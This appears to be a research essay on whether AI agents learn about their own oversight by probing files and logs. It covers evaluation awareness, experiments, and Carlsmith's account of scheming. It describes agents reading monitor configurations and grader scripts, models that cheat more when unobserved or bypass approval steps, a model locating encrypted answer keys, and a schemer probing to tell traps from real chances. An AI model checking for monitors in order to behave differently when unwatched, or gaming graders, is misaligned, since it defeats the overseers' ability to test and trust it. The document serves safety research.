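Carlsmith distinguishes general information from self-locating information, which concerns the model's own situation. To illustrate this, he tells any language model reading one of his footnotes that it is in training at OpenAI, on a particular server, and then admits that he made the details up. A model can learn from the footnote that such sentences exist, but not whether this one is true of itself.

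Developers also train models to give their own names. Carlsmith notes that a model could memorize "I am GPT-4" as the right reply to a question without connecting it to anything else it knows. But if it uses the fact sensibly in many situations, he thinks we should assume the model understands it.

The table lists the main sources of both kinds of knowledge for the agent that fixes the invoice bug.

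| Source | What the agent might learn | Kind of knowledge | What remains after the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from early training | Companies often score coding agents with hidden tests | General | All of it |
| Documents its developers train it on | Its name, its maker and how its maker tests models | Both | All of it |
| Cues in the prompt | This bug report reads like an exercise | Self-locating | Usually nothing |
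| Regularities absorbed in training | A scoring script usually runs after submission | Both | All of it |
| Its own probing | This repository logs every command | Self-locating | Usually nothing |

Probing adds most when the agent's other sources of information provide little. If the wording of the bug report already makes the agent fairly sure that it is in a test, opening files can add little to that. But if the bug report gives no clue about whether the monitor is on, the agent has to look to find out. In AISI's experiment with OpenClaw, the agent worked out an employee's full name by probing, which it could not have done from general knowledge of AI testing.

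An agent gets some self-locating information just by doing its job. Carlsmith imagines a software assistant that answers a user's email and has live access to the internet. It needs to know the date, the user and its own abilities, and it can read about the company that made it. He thinks coding may require less of this awareness, so developers could try to limit it in coding agents. But hiding facts from a capable model would be hard, because it can infer them from what it already knows.

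### What remains when an episode ends

When an episode ends, the billing agent loses what it read in the logging configuration unless it saved a note that it can reread or training changed its parameters in a way that reflects that information.

Training might strengthen the agent's habit of opening the file to check for a monitor, or it might strengthen only the written thought "the monitor is on". In the second case, the agent may keep writing that thought without checking, even in a repository where nobody is watching. So probing during training can leave an agent with a false belief about its situation later.

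After release, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so an agent can carry a discovery from one session to the next only through saved notes. Carlsmith assumes that developers may keep training models on samples of their work for users. If they do, discoveries made during that work could also affect the parameters. Later models may also learn what earlier agents found, though more slowly, by training on published transcripts and incident reports.

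### Learning about an environment without seeking information

Training can also teach an agent what its environment is like without rewarding it for finding out. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that work at a command line. Standard methods ignore the text that the terminal prints when they update the model. ECHO adds a second objective, which is to predict that text:

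total loss = loss on the agent's actions + 0.05 × loss on predicting the terminal's output

The agent only has to predict what its command will print, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It gets no credit for choosing an informative command.

The researchers tested what the agents had learned by measuring how well the agents predicted the terminal's replies to a different, stronger model. ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average error per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar tasks. If the error is in natural-log units, the first reduction is like raising the probability of each correct token from about 75% to 93%. Standard training hardly changed the error. The model's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 was also higher with ECHO, at 5.17% compared with 2.70% with standard training.

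Suppose developers use ECHO on the billing agent and every training repository logs commands in the same way. Each time a command prints the logging configuration, the agent practices predicting its contents, and it could soon memorize them. Shrivastava and colleagues found that their model memorized standard warning messages within about 60 training steps, so they left those messages out of the objective.

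This knowledge would make probing less rewarding, and a strong prediction objective may even discourage exploration. When the researchers raised its weight from 0.05 to 0.2, some agents collapsed into producing predictable but useless output.

However, an agent can learn to predict only output that a command has printed. An agent with a broad information-gain reward would open more files, and ECHO would then turn more of what it found into lasting knowledge. Nobody seems to have combined such a reward with ECHO. The ECHO experiments measured knowledge of terminals in general, not of graders or monitors.

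### How well models recognize tests

Much of the work on measuring situational awareness goes back to two projects. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests models with questions about what they are and what circumstances they are in. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) credit Needham and colleagues with the term "evaluation awareness" and look for the origin of this awareness in training. They compared a model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference as a direction in the model's activations, then checked whether this direction separated real user messages from benchmark questions.

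The direction separated user messages from benchmark questions in all six open models tested. At each model's best layer, it ranked a random user message and a random benchmark question correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Olmo 3, whose developers published copies from several stages of training, the separation was already present in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It became clearer when the model learned to imitate example answers, and changed little after that.

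A base model has never worked as an agent, so it can't have learned this by probing. It is less clear that the result shows self-locating knowledge, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, and a model that has read many benchmarks could represent that difference without concluding that it is being tested.

On questions designed to measure honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness. A prompt's position along the direction hardly helped predict whether the reply would mention a test. But some models mentioned tests more often when Heidari and colleagues pushed their activations toward the evaluation side.

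In more realistic settings, Anthropic's models also say they suspect they are being tested. In one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 sees that a machine is about to dispense ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin, with no pharmacist on duty. It calls this a "classic agentic safety test" and considers what the correct behavior for the evaluation would be.

To measure Mythos 5's situational awareness, Anthropic compared its activations with known directions, translated the activations into words, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures were high across Anthropic's behavioral tests and rose as scenarios became more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

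Scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion. Comparing activations barely distinguished them from real work, although the other two measures still did. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic used only the activation comparison and the follow-up question. Both distinguished fully invented conversations from real use, but each failed on one kind of more realistic scenario. The model voiced noticeable suspicion in about 6% of transcripts, mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

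More realistic tests could make probing more important. Once developers have removed the obvious signs of a test from the prompt, the remaining clues may be in file dates, network settings or old logs, which an agent would have to look for.

Awareness affected more of what models did in the newest measurements. According to cheema, it affected a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, and then 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or whether it made them better or worse.

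*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers only one environment, and it gives only a hint about the effect of probing, because the model learned from the prompt that it was in a test and didn't have to look for anything.

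### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

If test awareness improves a model's behavior, removing it should make the behavior worse. Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5 by weakening three directions in its activations while it worked through 200 test scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios in which the model often mentioned being tested.

Only one of the three directions clearly affected both how often the model mentioned tests and how it behaved. This direction came from comparing descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed and one that does not. Weakening it made Mythos 5 mention tests less and misbehave more. The model became more likely to accept claims of authority it could not check and to bypass steps that required approval. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare.

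The size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic also weakened directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. These controls changed misaligned behavior by a comparable or smaller amount, so some of the increase may come from altering the model in any way, rather than from weakening the test-related directions specifically.

In the transcripts that changed most, Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. That would be worrying in real use, because a model that does not suspect a test might notice the same dangerous prescription and still let the machine dispense it.

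*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity. A model may think a test measures what it can do or whether it will refuse, and these beliefs can lead to different behavior. The paper therefore recommends reporting how models interpret tests as well as how much researchers suppressed the models' awareness.

### Tests that leave something to find

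Most of these experiments measure what a model recognizes from clues already in a prompt or a finished conversation. They usually give it no way to look for more information, so a high score does not show that the model would investigate.

An early exception is *MISR*, whose agents worked in a Linux environment. Besides exploration tasks, it includes tasks in which the agent needs to discover something about itself. In one, the agent runs too slowly to solve a series of problems in time unless it finds and edits the configuration file that controls its speed. In another, a similar file limits how many messages the agent can send.

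These files contain self-locating facts, but not facts about oversight. Only the most capable models of 2024 did well on the tasks, performance fell as the researchers gave fewer hints, and no model passed the hardest versions. The researchers also used the system prompt that produced the best performance, so the results are much better evidence of what agents could discover with encouragement than of what they would look for on their own.

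Anthropic's behavioral tests now include a more direct measure, "unprompted boundary probing", which scores how far a model tests the limits of its sandbox, permissions, files or network without a reason connected to the task. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 scored near the minimum on most measures of potentially high-stakes behavior on its own initiative, even though it mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. This suggests that such behavior contributed little to the model's growing awareness.

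A test of premise 5 would compare what an agent knows about its oversight when it can explore with what it knows when it can't:

contribution of probing = accuracy when files are open − accuracy when files are locked

Suppose that in 55% of sessions where the logging configuration is locked, the billing agent correctly guesses whether the monitor is on. If the configuration is unlocked and the agent always reads it, its accuracy rises to 100%, so probing adds 45 percentage points. If the agent reads it in only 10% of sessions, its accuracy is 59.5% and probing adds 4.5 points. An agent that could learn a lot by probing may therefore learn very little because it rarely probes.

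### Could awareness and probing reinforce each other?

Some people who worry about probing expect a feedback loop. An agent that knows about hidden tests and monitors knows what to look for, and what it finds shows it what else to look for. For example, the billing agent might read the scoring script, see that a second program reviews its report, and then search for that program.

Whether such a loop grows depends on how many further discoveries each discovery leads to. If each leads to half a discovery on average, the agent makes two in total, counting the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and the search ends. If each leads to 0.9, the total is ten. Within one episode, the agent will also run out of facts to find. To continue across episodes, the loop needs notes or training updates that preserve what the agent learned. Awareness can also reduce probing, so the loop continues only if knowing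 about oversight raises new questions faster than it settles old ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 went through something like one cycle of the loop when it worked out that it was taking BrowseComp. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a set of online notes on the case, reports that the model first became suspicious because a question was oddly specific. It then investigated and confirmed its suspicion. This happened on only 2 of 1,266 problems, and one of those attempts used 40.5 million tokens. The model stopped once it had the answer, and nothing suggests that later sessions benefited.

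The o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied covers a longer period, but it supports only half of the loop. The model became more interested in graders, but this did not make it significantly better at telling tests from real use. It should have improved if its searches were adding to its awareness.

Researchers could get better evidence by testing each direction separately. To test whether awareness increases probing, they could give some agents a page of true facts about their oversight and others an equally long page about the company's offices, then count how often each group looks for oversight facts that neither page covers. To test whether probing increases awareness, they could train two agents identically, except that one can't open the files about oversight, and then compare how well the agents understand their situation in new environments. If both effects appeared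 and grew over training, that would be good evidence that awareness and probing reinforce each other.

### Awareness is only one requirement for scheming

Carlsmith calls an AI "scheming" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. He discusses three requirements for this. The model must be situationally aware, care about what happens after the episode ends, and believe that scoring well now will give it or other AIs more power, which will help it get what it wants later.

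An agent can meet the first requirement without the others. If the billing agent reads the logging configuration and tells its user that the monitor is misconfigured, it knows about its oversight and is helping to fix it. If it reads the scoring script only to earn the point for this bug, it may mislead its grader, but it has no plan beyond the episode.

Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and receives ordinary training on varied, long tasks. This estimate already assumes situational awareness, so evidence that probing increases awareness would not by itself raise the estimate. It is also unclear how much detail a schemer needs to know about its situation. Carlsmith points out that a model could decide to score well now and later learn who it is.

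Probing could still affect when a model becomes aware enough to scheme. Before that point, training penalizes schemer-like goals whenever they reduce the model's reward. Afterwards, a model with such goals can protect them by scoring well. Carlsmith therefore suggests shaping a model's goals before it reaches that point. An agent that investigates its training might leave less time for this, although current models already know a lot about AI training before they begin to act as agents.

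A schemer would also have its own reason to probe, because it would need to tell real opportunities from traps. It might read the logging configuration before doing anything its developers would object to. Probing would then be a result of scheming. Developers might catch such an agent by planting a configuration file that falsely lists the monitor as off.
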